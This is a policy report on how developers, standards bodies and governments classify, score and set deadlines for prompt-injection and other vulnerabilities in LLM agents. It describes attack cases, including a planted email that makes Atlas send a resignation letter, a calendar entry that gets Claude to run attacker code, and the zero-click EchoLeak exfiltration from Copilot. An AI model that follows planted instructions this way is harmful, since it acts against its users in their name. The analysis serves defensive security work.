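# Response Thresholds for Known Vulnerabilities in Deployed LLM Agents

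## Background: known vulnerabilities, severity levels and deadlines

A response threshold is the level of severity or evidence at which a rule requires a particular action on a security weakness within a set time. For example, a software company might commit to fixing its most dangerous flaws within a fixed number of days, or a government might order its agencies to install a fix by a certain date. Such rules were developed for ordinary software, where a flaw is usually a coding mistake that a corrected version removes. Companies and governments now also apply them to LLM agents, which are systems in which a large language model (LLM) reads inputs and takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command shell. Agents contain plenty of ordinary code with the same kinds of mistakes, but their language models also have a weakness, prompt injection, that has no complete fix. This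 causes much of the difficulty in setting deadlines for agents.

The rules concern known vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone able to act on them has found or has learned of from a report.

### How a message can redirect an agent

An agent works in a loop. The model receives text and picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model picks again. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts around the model as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Designers intend agents to run without continuous human intervention, so an email assistant might open thirty messages and answer two before its user looks at the screen.

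A prompt is the text a model works from. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched so far. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts that text into content the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry.

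OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration against Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. An attacker sends the user an email that instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email while working on this, which puts the attacker's instruction in the prompt alongside the user's request. The model treats the attacker's instruction as authoritative, so the agent sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

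In this example, the mail system delivered a message and the agent sent one, as they were designed to do. Nobody stole a password or broke into a server. The attack was zero-click, meaning that it worked without the user doing anything with the malicious email. OpenAI's automated attacker, a language model trained to search for such attacks, found it.

### Bugs, unsafe permissions and instruction confusion

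There may be quite different reasons why an agent sends an email it should not have sent, and what can be done about it depends on the reason.

A vulnerability may come from an ordinary bug in the code around the model. For example, the program might fail to check who is making a request, or leave a login token where other programs can read it. A programmer can remove the bug by correcting the code, and the maker then ships the new version. Deadlines measured in days suit such bugs well.

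With an unsafe permission or configuration, the code works as intended, but the agent can reach more than its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of an email assistant with write access to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Narrowing the permission can remove this weakness completely, though the agent usually loses some function. The person who can narrow it is often an administrator at the customer rather than the agent's maker.

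The resignation email exploited instruction confusion, the model's failure to tell instructions from data. A patch cannot remove this failure, but retraining, filters and warnings in the prompt can make it rarer, and tighter permissions can make it less harmful.

Real cases mix these causes. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that the security firm LayerX found a vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude model to calendars, email and programs on the user's own computer. If a user vaguely asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of things, a manipulated calendar entry could lead it to download and run an attacker's code. Claude's mistake was instruction confusion, because it followed text in a calendar entry. The attacker could take over the whole machine because of a permission problem, since the extensions, according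 to LayerX, ran with full system privileges and no isolation. Isolating them would have prevented the takeover, but Claude could still have mistaken text in a calendar entry for instructions.

A patch can also close one route for prompt injection without changing the model. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, lists prompt injection as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. By mid-November 2026, that entry had 29 individual vulnerabilities attached to it. One affects DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program, in versions up to 2.52.0, and version 2.53.0 fixes it. The flaw was in a single function that handled material for the prompt, so the maintainers could fix it like any other bug. The fix did not make the underlying language model better at recognising planted instructions, and another route into the prompt would need another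 fix. When a company announces that it has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability, the fix is normally this narrow.

### Why prompt injection has no complete patch

Many security engineers approach prompt injection with SQL injection in mind. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have the database execute it. Programmers have known for years how to prevent this. They use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

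In December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. David C is technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. An LLM has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and an attacker's email. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still does not separate the two. Filters for known attack phrases are even less effective, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C concludes that prompt injection may never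 be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C proposes instead treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C holds that they cannot fix it in an LLM. They should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and use ordinary software outside the model to limit the harm. One rule David C recommends, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger should not have. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

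This argument is based on how the models work, and it shows only that no present technique gives a guarantee. It does not rule out a future architecture that could, and David C's own wording ("may never", "a good chance") leaves that open. Only experiments can show how often attacks succeed against a well-defended model. The argument also applies to models more than to products. An agent that can read strangers' email but cannot send anything may be fooled by the resignation message without any consequence.

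OpenAI reached a similar position two weeks later. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people, but expected quick responses to keep lowering the risk. The admission is somewhat credible because a company selling an agent has little to gain from saying the agent cannot be made safe against a class of attack, though saying so also lowers customers' expectations.

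The NCSC has not withdrawn the argument in its later statements. The joint guidance of May 2026, which the NCSC co-wrote, treats prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from their models and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the agency added interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice responds to incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions, so it covers more than prompt injection, but it is consistent with the earlier argument. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency warns against relying on a model's built-in safeguards or on prompting alone, and wants every operator to be able to "pull the plug"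 on an agent immediately.

### From a report to a closed case

Whoever receives a report about an agent has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The most widely used public reference is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international programme that gives each vulnerability in a product a unique public identifier. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and the maker of the affected product often gets the first chance to do so. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

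That definition fairly clearly covers the resignation email, since the attacker caused the sending of a message the user never wanted, but several provisions leave room for dispute. Insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, but an assigner may exclude defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should normally not count, so a new wording that evades a prompt injection filter may not receive its own identifier. The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further and argues that CVE identifiers belong to applications and frameworks, while a model's susceptibility to adversarial input is a statistical property that application designers must work around. Minutes of the CVE Board, the programme's governing body, record a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive identifiers, and its drafters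 also place most of the issues in applications. On this view, a report is more likely to receive an identifier if it says "this product let a planted email send mail in the user's name" than if it says "the model obeyed a planted email", which describes model behaviour rather than a vulnerability.

A report that qualifies then needs a severity level, such as Critical or Important, based on how much harm the vulnerability could do. Large developers publish their own severity tables. The common public measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether a user must do something, and how much damage follows. A CVSS score should be stated with its version, because the same flaw can score differently under each. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw, for example, scores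 6.3 under version 3.1 and 5.3 under version 4.0.

The severity grade usually determines how long the responsible party has to respond, but rules differ on when that period begins. It may begin when the report arrives, when the maker confirms the flaw, when a fix is released, or when there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains the main public record of exploited vulnerabilities, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A vulnerability is added because someone has exploited it, whatever its CVSS score.

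Coordinated disclosure sets a separate deadline. The finder reports the vulnerability privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period, which gives the maker time to work and a reason not to delay. The CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy, so each finder and maker must agree on how long to keep the vulnerability private.

Rules also differ on which responses count as meeting a deadline. Remediation removes the vulnerability, as the new version of DeepSeek-Reasonix did. Mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for example by retraining a model so that fewer attacks by planted email succeed. The maker or operator can also disable the feature until something better is ready, for instance by removing an email agent's ability to send. The last option is to accept the risk and do nothing more. LayerX says that Anthropic chose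 this in the calendar case, which LayerX had rated 10 out of 10, on the grounds that the behaviour matched the intended design and a fix would make the agent less useful. Accepting a risk is not always negligent. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a CISA official told security leaders to prepare to convince their superiors that never patching something can be an option, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

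For instruction confusion, which outcome a rule accepts matters more than how many days it allows. If the rule accepts only remediation, nobody can fix the underlying weakness by the deadline, so people will tend to close the reported route and call the case remediated. They can easily satisfy a rule that accepts any mitigation by adding a filter that fails once the attack is reworded.

### Who can act

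*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, divides responsibility by role. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" deploy one within their own infrastructure or maintain it, and "end-users" are the employees and consumers who use it. For agents, it helps to split developers further, because the company that trains the model is often not the one that builds a product around it. One company can also hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with Atlas.

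The model developer can retrain the model to resist planted instructions, which helps every product built on it, but generally cannot see what each customer has connected to the model. The product maker can fix the code, remove tools and require confirmation before consequential actions. The organisation that deploys the agent controls the agent's permissions in its own deployment and can switch it off there. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives, and that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who can stop it.

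Users can do the least about these vulnerabilities. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. This advice is sensible, but the user in OpenAI's demonstration had given a narrow instruction and the agent still sent the resignation.

ETSI's standard requires developers to provide security updates where possible and notify operators, who must deliver the updates to end-users. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. This second duty fits prompt injection closely because it covers threats that remain unresolved. The provisions on updates do not set a deadline in days.

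How fast a fix reaches users depends on where the software runs. OpenAI rolled out a retrained model to all Atlas users centrally, while users of DeepSeek-Reasonix stay exposed until they install version 2.53.0. In the second case, the maker's response time ends with the release and the user's begins. A central change is quicker, but customers may never learn that they were at risk. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that CVE's inclusion rules once covered only software that customers control or can install, which excluded cloud services. The current rules forbid assigners to decide whether a vulnerability qualifies based on the type of technology alone, and list cloud and AI among the examples. They recommend public disclosure and an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or when someone other than the supplier has to act. A less serious flaw that a cloud provider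 repairs by itself meets neither condition, and it may leave no public record that shows how long it stayed open.

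## Severity levels and fix times in developers' published rules

A developer can fix its own cloud service without leaving a public record, so its published rules are often the best evidence of which weaknesses it treats as vulnerabilities and how urgent it considers them. Microsoft publishes a severity classification written for AI systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reveal their thresholds mainly through bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. Bounty rules are weaker evidence because a company can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the problem.

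### When a manipulated model counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft currently defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that make a model produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The attacker must be able to extract another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue", gives it no severity level, and assesses it separately under its Responsible AI principles.

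Microsoft drew this line differently in the first version of its severity classification, from August 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced that version, called the attack "command injection" and counted it as a vulnerability if the injected text substantially changed the model's behaviour. Injecting irrelevant information did not qualify, but injecting a command that made the model perform a completely different task did. A manipulated response was out of scope if only the attacker saw it, and received a higher severity if other users saw it or if it fed into decisions about them.

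The change matters for attacks that cause harm by misleading the person who reads the output. Suppose a planted email makes an assistant tell its user that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, and the user pays it. The agent has leaked nothing and taken no privileged action. Under the 2023 wording, the attack's severity was higher because the manipulated response reached another user. Under the current wording, it looks like a content-related issue, even though the user lost money to an attack. Microsoft's decision to narrow the definition is understandable, because models also give wrong answers without any attacker and a security team cannot investigate them all.

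OpenAI instead opened a second programme. Under an earlier version of its Security Bug Bounty rules, researchers had to report model-related issues through a feedback form and received no payment for them. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. Reports of other harmful agent behaviour must show "plausible and material harm". Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can move cases between them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services among the products covered.

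*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. News reports about its scope seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that users themselves write to make a model break its developer's rules) and alignment issues as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injections as covered. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes two of Google's own examples, which help to explain the difference: an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google appears to exclude prompt injection when the only result is bad content, and to accept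 it when it causes one of the harms on its list.

That list has eight categories. The most serious is an attack that changes the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as TechRadar quotes it. The others include leaking sensitive data without the user's approval, stealing a model's parameters, persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, using server-side features without authorisation and causing a lasting denial of service. Phishing also qualifies if the attacker can place persistent HTML code on a Google-branded page that other users see.

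The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty rules focuses on infrastructure and code. It excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and does not mention prompt injection by name. The rules would probably exclude planted text that makes Claude give a false answer, but cover planted text that gets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to run a command without the user's permission, because Anthropic treats bypasses of the permission prompt as vulnerabilities.

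The resignation email attack in OpenAI's demonstration shows how these rules differ. It would be Critical under Microsoft's classification because the agent acted in the user's name and the user did not interact with the malicious message. OpenAI's bounty would accept the attack if it worked at least half the time. Google would probably place an equivalent attack on Gmail in its most serious category. It is unclear how Anthropic's rules would apply, since the agent had permission to send email and no code malfunctioned.

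### What makes a vulnerability more severe

Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection that qualifies under its classification mainly by whether the victim has to interact with it. An attack that steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important if it needs one or more clicks. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is to carry out. In its rules for conventional software, Microsoft may likewise lower a Critical server vulnerability to Important if exploiting it requires user interaction.

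The reasoning is that a person who has to act may notice something wrong, and that attackers find it harder to reach many victims at once. This reasoning fits agents less well. If the email agent had asked "Send this message?" and its user had pressed yes, the attack would have needed a click, so Microsoft might rate it Important. That would be reasonable if the user read the request carefully, but someone who approves dozens of requests a day may provide little protection. Microsoft does not say in its classification whether routine approvals count as interaction.

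Microsoft's classification also allows two ratings for what may be the same loss. Using a crafted input to make a model reveal another user's confidential input is "input extraction", which is rated Important, while taking another user's data through zero-click prompt injection is rated Critical. A triager could reasonably give some incidents either rating. Microsoft describes the classification as guidelines, so its engineers can presumably resolve such cases, but an outside researcher cannot predict the result with confidence.

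Google's rewards roughly indicate what it considers serious. They depend on the consequence of the attack and on which of three product tiers it affects. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace applications, and the third tier covers most other AI integrations. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Reports of attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can bring the total to $30,000.

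For its most important products, Google therefore pays more for a harmful action than for a leak, whereas Microsoft grades them equally. The companies also seem to disagree about stolen models. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists model theft among the smaller issues, worth up to $5,000, while Microsoft rates it Critical if the model is confidential. Rewards also depend on how much a company wants researchers to look at a product, so they are only an approximate guide to severity.

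The changes that Google announced in 2026 mostly concern bounty programmes other than its AI programme. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reports that Google overhauled its Android and Chrome bounties in the spring, with a top Android reward of $1.5 million and lower payments for Chrome. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. A new disclosure policy, which took effect on 1 December, covers the general Google and Alphabet bounty and does not name the AI programme.

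At OpenAI, the reward for reporting an agent hijack may depend heavily on which programme accepts the report. The Safety Bug Bounty launched with a maximum of $7,500. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty, where the new base rewards for critical vulnerabilities in core products are up to $30,000, or $100,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Researchers who find a successful prompt injection therefore have a good financial reason to look for an ordinary bug that contributed to it. Finding one probably helps OpenAI's engineers too, because they can fix it.

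Anthropic's rules contain no severity table. They distinguish core from non-core products and treat any research preview or beta as non-core for its first month. Anthropic's payments are a particularly poor guide to severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic paid $100 for an attack on one of its agents and raised the attack's severity score, already critical, from 9.3 to 9.4.

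### Reproducibility and the 50% rule

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next attempt. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty therefore requires an agent hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not explain the figure, but some minimum is practical because engineers who cannot reproduce an attack will struggle to find its cause and cannot tell whether a change has stopped it. An attack that works half the time will very probably succeed at least once in five attempts.

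This matters more because there are so many reports. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) attributes the October pause to a wave of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. Google's *Expanding Transparency* counts 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and says the average report has become three times as long because AI agents also write the reports. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports written by AI without further investigation. Its 2024 programme for model flaws had a similar policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), that programme would not accept a single, non-repeatable case of a model revealing credit card information.

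The 50% rule excludes attacks that succeed rarely but are still worth attempting. An attacker can send the same malicious email to thousands of people, so even a success rate of a few per cent could produce many victims. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the requirement far too high a burden, because the right vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it can be reproduced in only one scenario.

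The essay says that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, which was before the public launch, and that the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also considers it possible that too few researchers know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. The number of rewards doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know how many reports OpenAI rejected, and how many of those it rejected for falling below 50%.

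The announcement also does not say how many attempts a researcher must make, which makes the results hard to interpret. If four were enough, an attack with a true success rate of 10% would succeed at least twice, and so qualify, about 5% of the time. A researcher who tried many such attacks could expect some to qualify by luck. An attack with a true rate of 60% would fail to qualify about 18% of the time. OpenAI may also retrain the model between the report and the triage, which could lower a real attack's success rate below the threshold without stopping the attack.

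The 50% rule seems defensible as a condition for payment, but it would be a bad way to decide which attacks are dangerous. In its published rules, OpenAI uses it only to decide payment, and only for prompt injection and the resulting data theft. A hijack that depends on a bug in the code might still qualify for the Security Bug Bounty.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations must be able to address the issue. This condition is less prominent but may exclude more reports. OpenAI says the programme rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report that an agent sends email without asking its user meets the condition, because OpenAI can add a confirmation. A report that the model confuses instructions with data arguably does not, because nobody knows specific steps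 that would fix it. The underlying weakness would therefore fall outside the programme even when an attack works every time.

### What an exclusion means

Microsoft's classification lists extracting the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, as "not in scope", however confidential the instructions are. It gives no reason. This appears to be another change, since the 2023 announcement included the system prompt among the kinds of data whose confidentiality determined severity.

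A plausible reason is that developers should never have relied on the system prompt to keep a secret, because the model processes it together with the user's messages and users can ask about it in endless ways. On this view, the mistake is putting a password in the system prompt, and extracting it only reveals that mistake. The argument is fairly convincing, although an attacker can also learn from a leaked system prompt which tools an agent has and what rules it follows. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty for flaws in other companies' models, does pay for extraction, but its listed reward of $100 is the lowest on its scale, and it marks the category as not applicable to some models.

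The main bounties of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks, but all three companies address them in other ways. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback functions in its products, because it does not consider a bounty the right format for them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays separately for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that believes this has little reason to pay for each new jailbreak, but may still pay for one that defeats its safeguards generally.

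A developer may also exclude a weakness because it is working on a fix. Under the criteria for its first AI bounty, Google (2023) gave no reward for issues it already knew about. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic said it was developing a broader fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt and run commands. It still welcomed reports of such attacks, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them. Anthropic considered these bypasses serious enough to justify a project of their own, so its rewards alone don't show how much it cared about them.

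Other exclusions do show that a developer has accepted a risk, so each exclusion needs to be read individually. If Claude Code's users turn on a mode that automatically accepts edits, the agent can change every file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then execute those files. Under Anthropic's rules, this is the responsibility of the user who enabled the mode and not a vulnerability in Claude Code, so a fix should not be expected.

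Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This is sensible for ordinary software, where correcting one faulty function may fix ten reported problems. But the rules do not define how broadly Anthropic interprets a common cause. Every prompt injection attack exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data, so a literal reading could mean that only the first report of prompt injection would ever earn a bounty, though Anthropic presumably does not intend this.

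Conversely, a report can fall within a bounty's scope without leading to a change. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounty, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, and about one in six led a product team to make a mitigation. Some of the other reports will have been invalid or duplicates, so one in six is not the share of real vulnerabilities that Google fixed. Google found a similar rate across its wider bounty programme.

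Google's use of the word "mitigations" fits the history of its AI bounty, which was part of a programme for abuse risks until October 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a feature. For an abuse risk, Google would often keep the feature and add protections against exploitation at scale, and prompt injection fits this description rather well.

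### Commitments on fix times

None of the published rules discussed here commits its developer to fixing an agent vulnerability within a stated number of days.

| Developer | What counts | What raises severity or reward | Main exclusions | Public fix time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions | No user interaction (Critical instead of Important); ease of exploitation | System prompt extraction; manipulated output alone goes to a separate assessment | No commitment to a period |
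| OpenAI (Safety Bug Bounty) | Agent hijacks that cause harm or leak data and work at least 50% of the time; other agent behaviour with plausible and material harm | Higher rewards for severe, consistently reproducible issues with clear remedial steps | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | No commitment to a period |
| Google (AI programme, as described by SecurityWeek) | Attacks that change accounts or data, leak information or cause other listed harms | Higher rewards for changes to accounts or data and for flagship products | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues that affect only content | No number of days; a general pledge of a "sensible timeframe" |
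| Anthropic | Reproducible vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | No severity table in the rules; core and non-core products differ | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | No commitment to a period; acknowledgement within three business days |

The promises that do exist are general. In its classification for online services, Microsoft promises to always prioritise Important and Critical issues, but does not say how long fixing them will take. Google's pledge to fix vulnerabilities in a sensible timeframe applies to its bounty programme generally. Anthropic promises to "promptly take appropriate steps to address, mitigate, or remediate" a confirmed vulnerability as far as is feasible. This wording allows the company to reduce a risk without removing it, and to do less if a fix proves impractical.

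Anthropic's newer rules are slightly less specific than its older ones. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promised to confirm a remediation strategy, where applicable, "within an established timeline". The bounty rules of May 2026 still promise to update the researcher and to complete the investigation promptly, but they omit the timeline, which makes little practical difference because Anthropic had not published its length. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed its older reporting programme to new submissions and sent researchers to the bounty.

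The developers set no deadline even for ordinary bugs, which make up much of what their bounties cover, so the lack of a complete fix for instruction confusion does not fully explain the missing deadlines. They could also set and meet deadlines for containment, even for prompt injection. For example, a developer could promise to disable an affected tool within a week whenever a zero-click attack can expose users' data, and to restore it once a better protection is ready. Companies may avoid such a promise because of the legal exposure, or because switching off a popular feature is expensive, but they give no reason in their rules.

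Without a public commitment to fix times, customers comparing agents cannot use developers' published rules to find out how long a serious vulnerability might stay open, and researchers have no agreed date after which a developer is late. The lack of a commitment does not show that fixes are slow, because governments impose some binding deadlines and developers may have unpublished internal ones.

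More public records would help. OpenAI (2025) commits to assigning CVE identifiers to security issues that outsiders report in its systems and to publishing the records. From December 2026, Google automatically publishes new reports that earned $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after the reward. If this policy includes the AI programme, it would cover many of that programme's most serious findings. Reports of vulnerabilities that Google has not fixed do not become public this way.

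### Deadlines that finders set

Researchers can set a deadline for a fix by announcing when they will publish a vulnerability. One example is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under its 2021 policy, a maker has 90 days to release a fix before the team publishes the details, or 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. If the maker meets the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users have time to install the fix.

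The period is shorter for flaws under attack because the risks are different. Secrecy protects users while only the finder and the maker know about a vulnerability. Once attackers know too, it mainly prevents users from defending themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature.

For an agent that runs on its developer's servers, the extra 30 days matter less, because the developer can update everyone at once. Publication is more complicated when the cause is instruction confusion, because others can try the same idea on a competitor's agent even if the developer has blocked the published attack. But keeping the details secret indefinitely would leave customers unable to judge which permissions were safe to grant. Seven days should be enough to disable a tool, though perhaps not to retrain a model and test it properly.

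The developers' rules differ in how much control researchers keep over when they publish. Google asks for reasonable advance notice. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation, and its rules set no limit on how long that may take. Anthropic may rarely refuse in practice, but the rules let it decide how long the wait lasts. A researcher who publishes after 90 days without confirmation might lose the policy's safe harbour, which is Anthropic's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules.

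These companies also report vulnerabilities in other organizations' software, which reverses their interests. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it, in certain circumstances, to inform the public or bodies such as CISA without the software maker's consent. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities it has found. Before it notifies the software's maintainer, it publishes only a date and a hash, a short code computed from data that can later show that the data has not changed. Once it has sent the report, it adds the status, severity assessments and date of discovery, so outsiders can see that an unresolved case exists and how serious it is without learning enough to exploit it. It names the affected project when the disclosure period ends. Developers could keep a similar ledger of vulnerabilities in their own agents.

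## Scoring systems and tests of how well they rank agent vulnerabilities

A rule that sets a deadline for each severity level works only if different people would assign the same flaw the same level. Microsoft has its own severity table, but most public records use CVSS. Two other methods matter for agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, produces a decision about how soon to act instead of a number.

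### How a CVSS 4.0 base score is built

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has four groups of metrics: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. Most published scores use only the Base group, which describes the flaw itself. The Threat group adds whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and the Environmental group adds the circumstances of a particular organisation. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) therefore describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk.

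An analyst calculates a base score by answering eleven questions. Five concern exploitability: where the attacker can reach the system from, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to act. For the other six, which concern impact, the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems the attack reaches through it. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the possible answers.

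Version 3.1 gave each answer a numerical weight and combined the weights in a formula. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how version 4.0 uses a lookup table instead. The calculator first converts the answers into a six-digit code, the MacroVector, in which each digit summarises several related answers. For example, one digit covers the attacker's location, the privileges needed and user interaction. The calculator then looks up the code in a table of 270 scores. Each score belongs to the most severe combination of answers that shares the code, so the calculator subtracts a little if the actual answers are milder.

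A flaw with the worst answer to every question scores 10.0. In OWASP's worked examples, the score falls to 9.4 if the only difference is that the flaw requires active user interaction, and to 9.3 if the only difference is that it has no impact on subsequent systems. All three scores are Critical, which starts at 9.0. High starts at 7.0, Medium starts at 4.0, and Low covers scores above zero but below 4.0.

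### Why two analysts can score the same injection differently

EchoLeak is a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that stayed unread until the user asked Copilot a routine question and Copilot retrieved the message as background. The flaw has two published CVSS 3.1 scores. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a primary score of 7.5 (High).

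The two scores use the same exploitability ratings and a High rating for loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity, where the other score has none, and a change of "scope", meaning that the attack affected resources under a different security authority from the vulnerable component. Under the version 3.1 formula, the change of scope alone would have raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity alone to 8.2. Both are still High, so the flaw is Critical only if an analyst accepts both of Microsoft's judgements.

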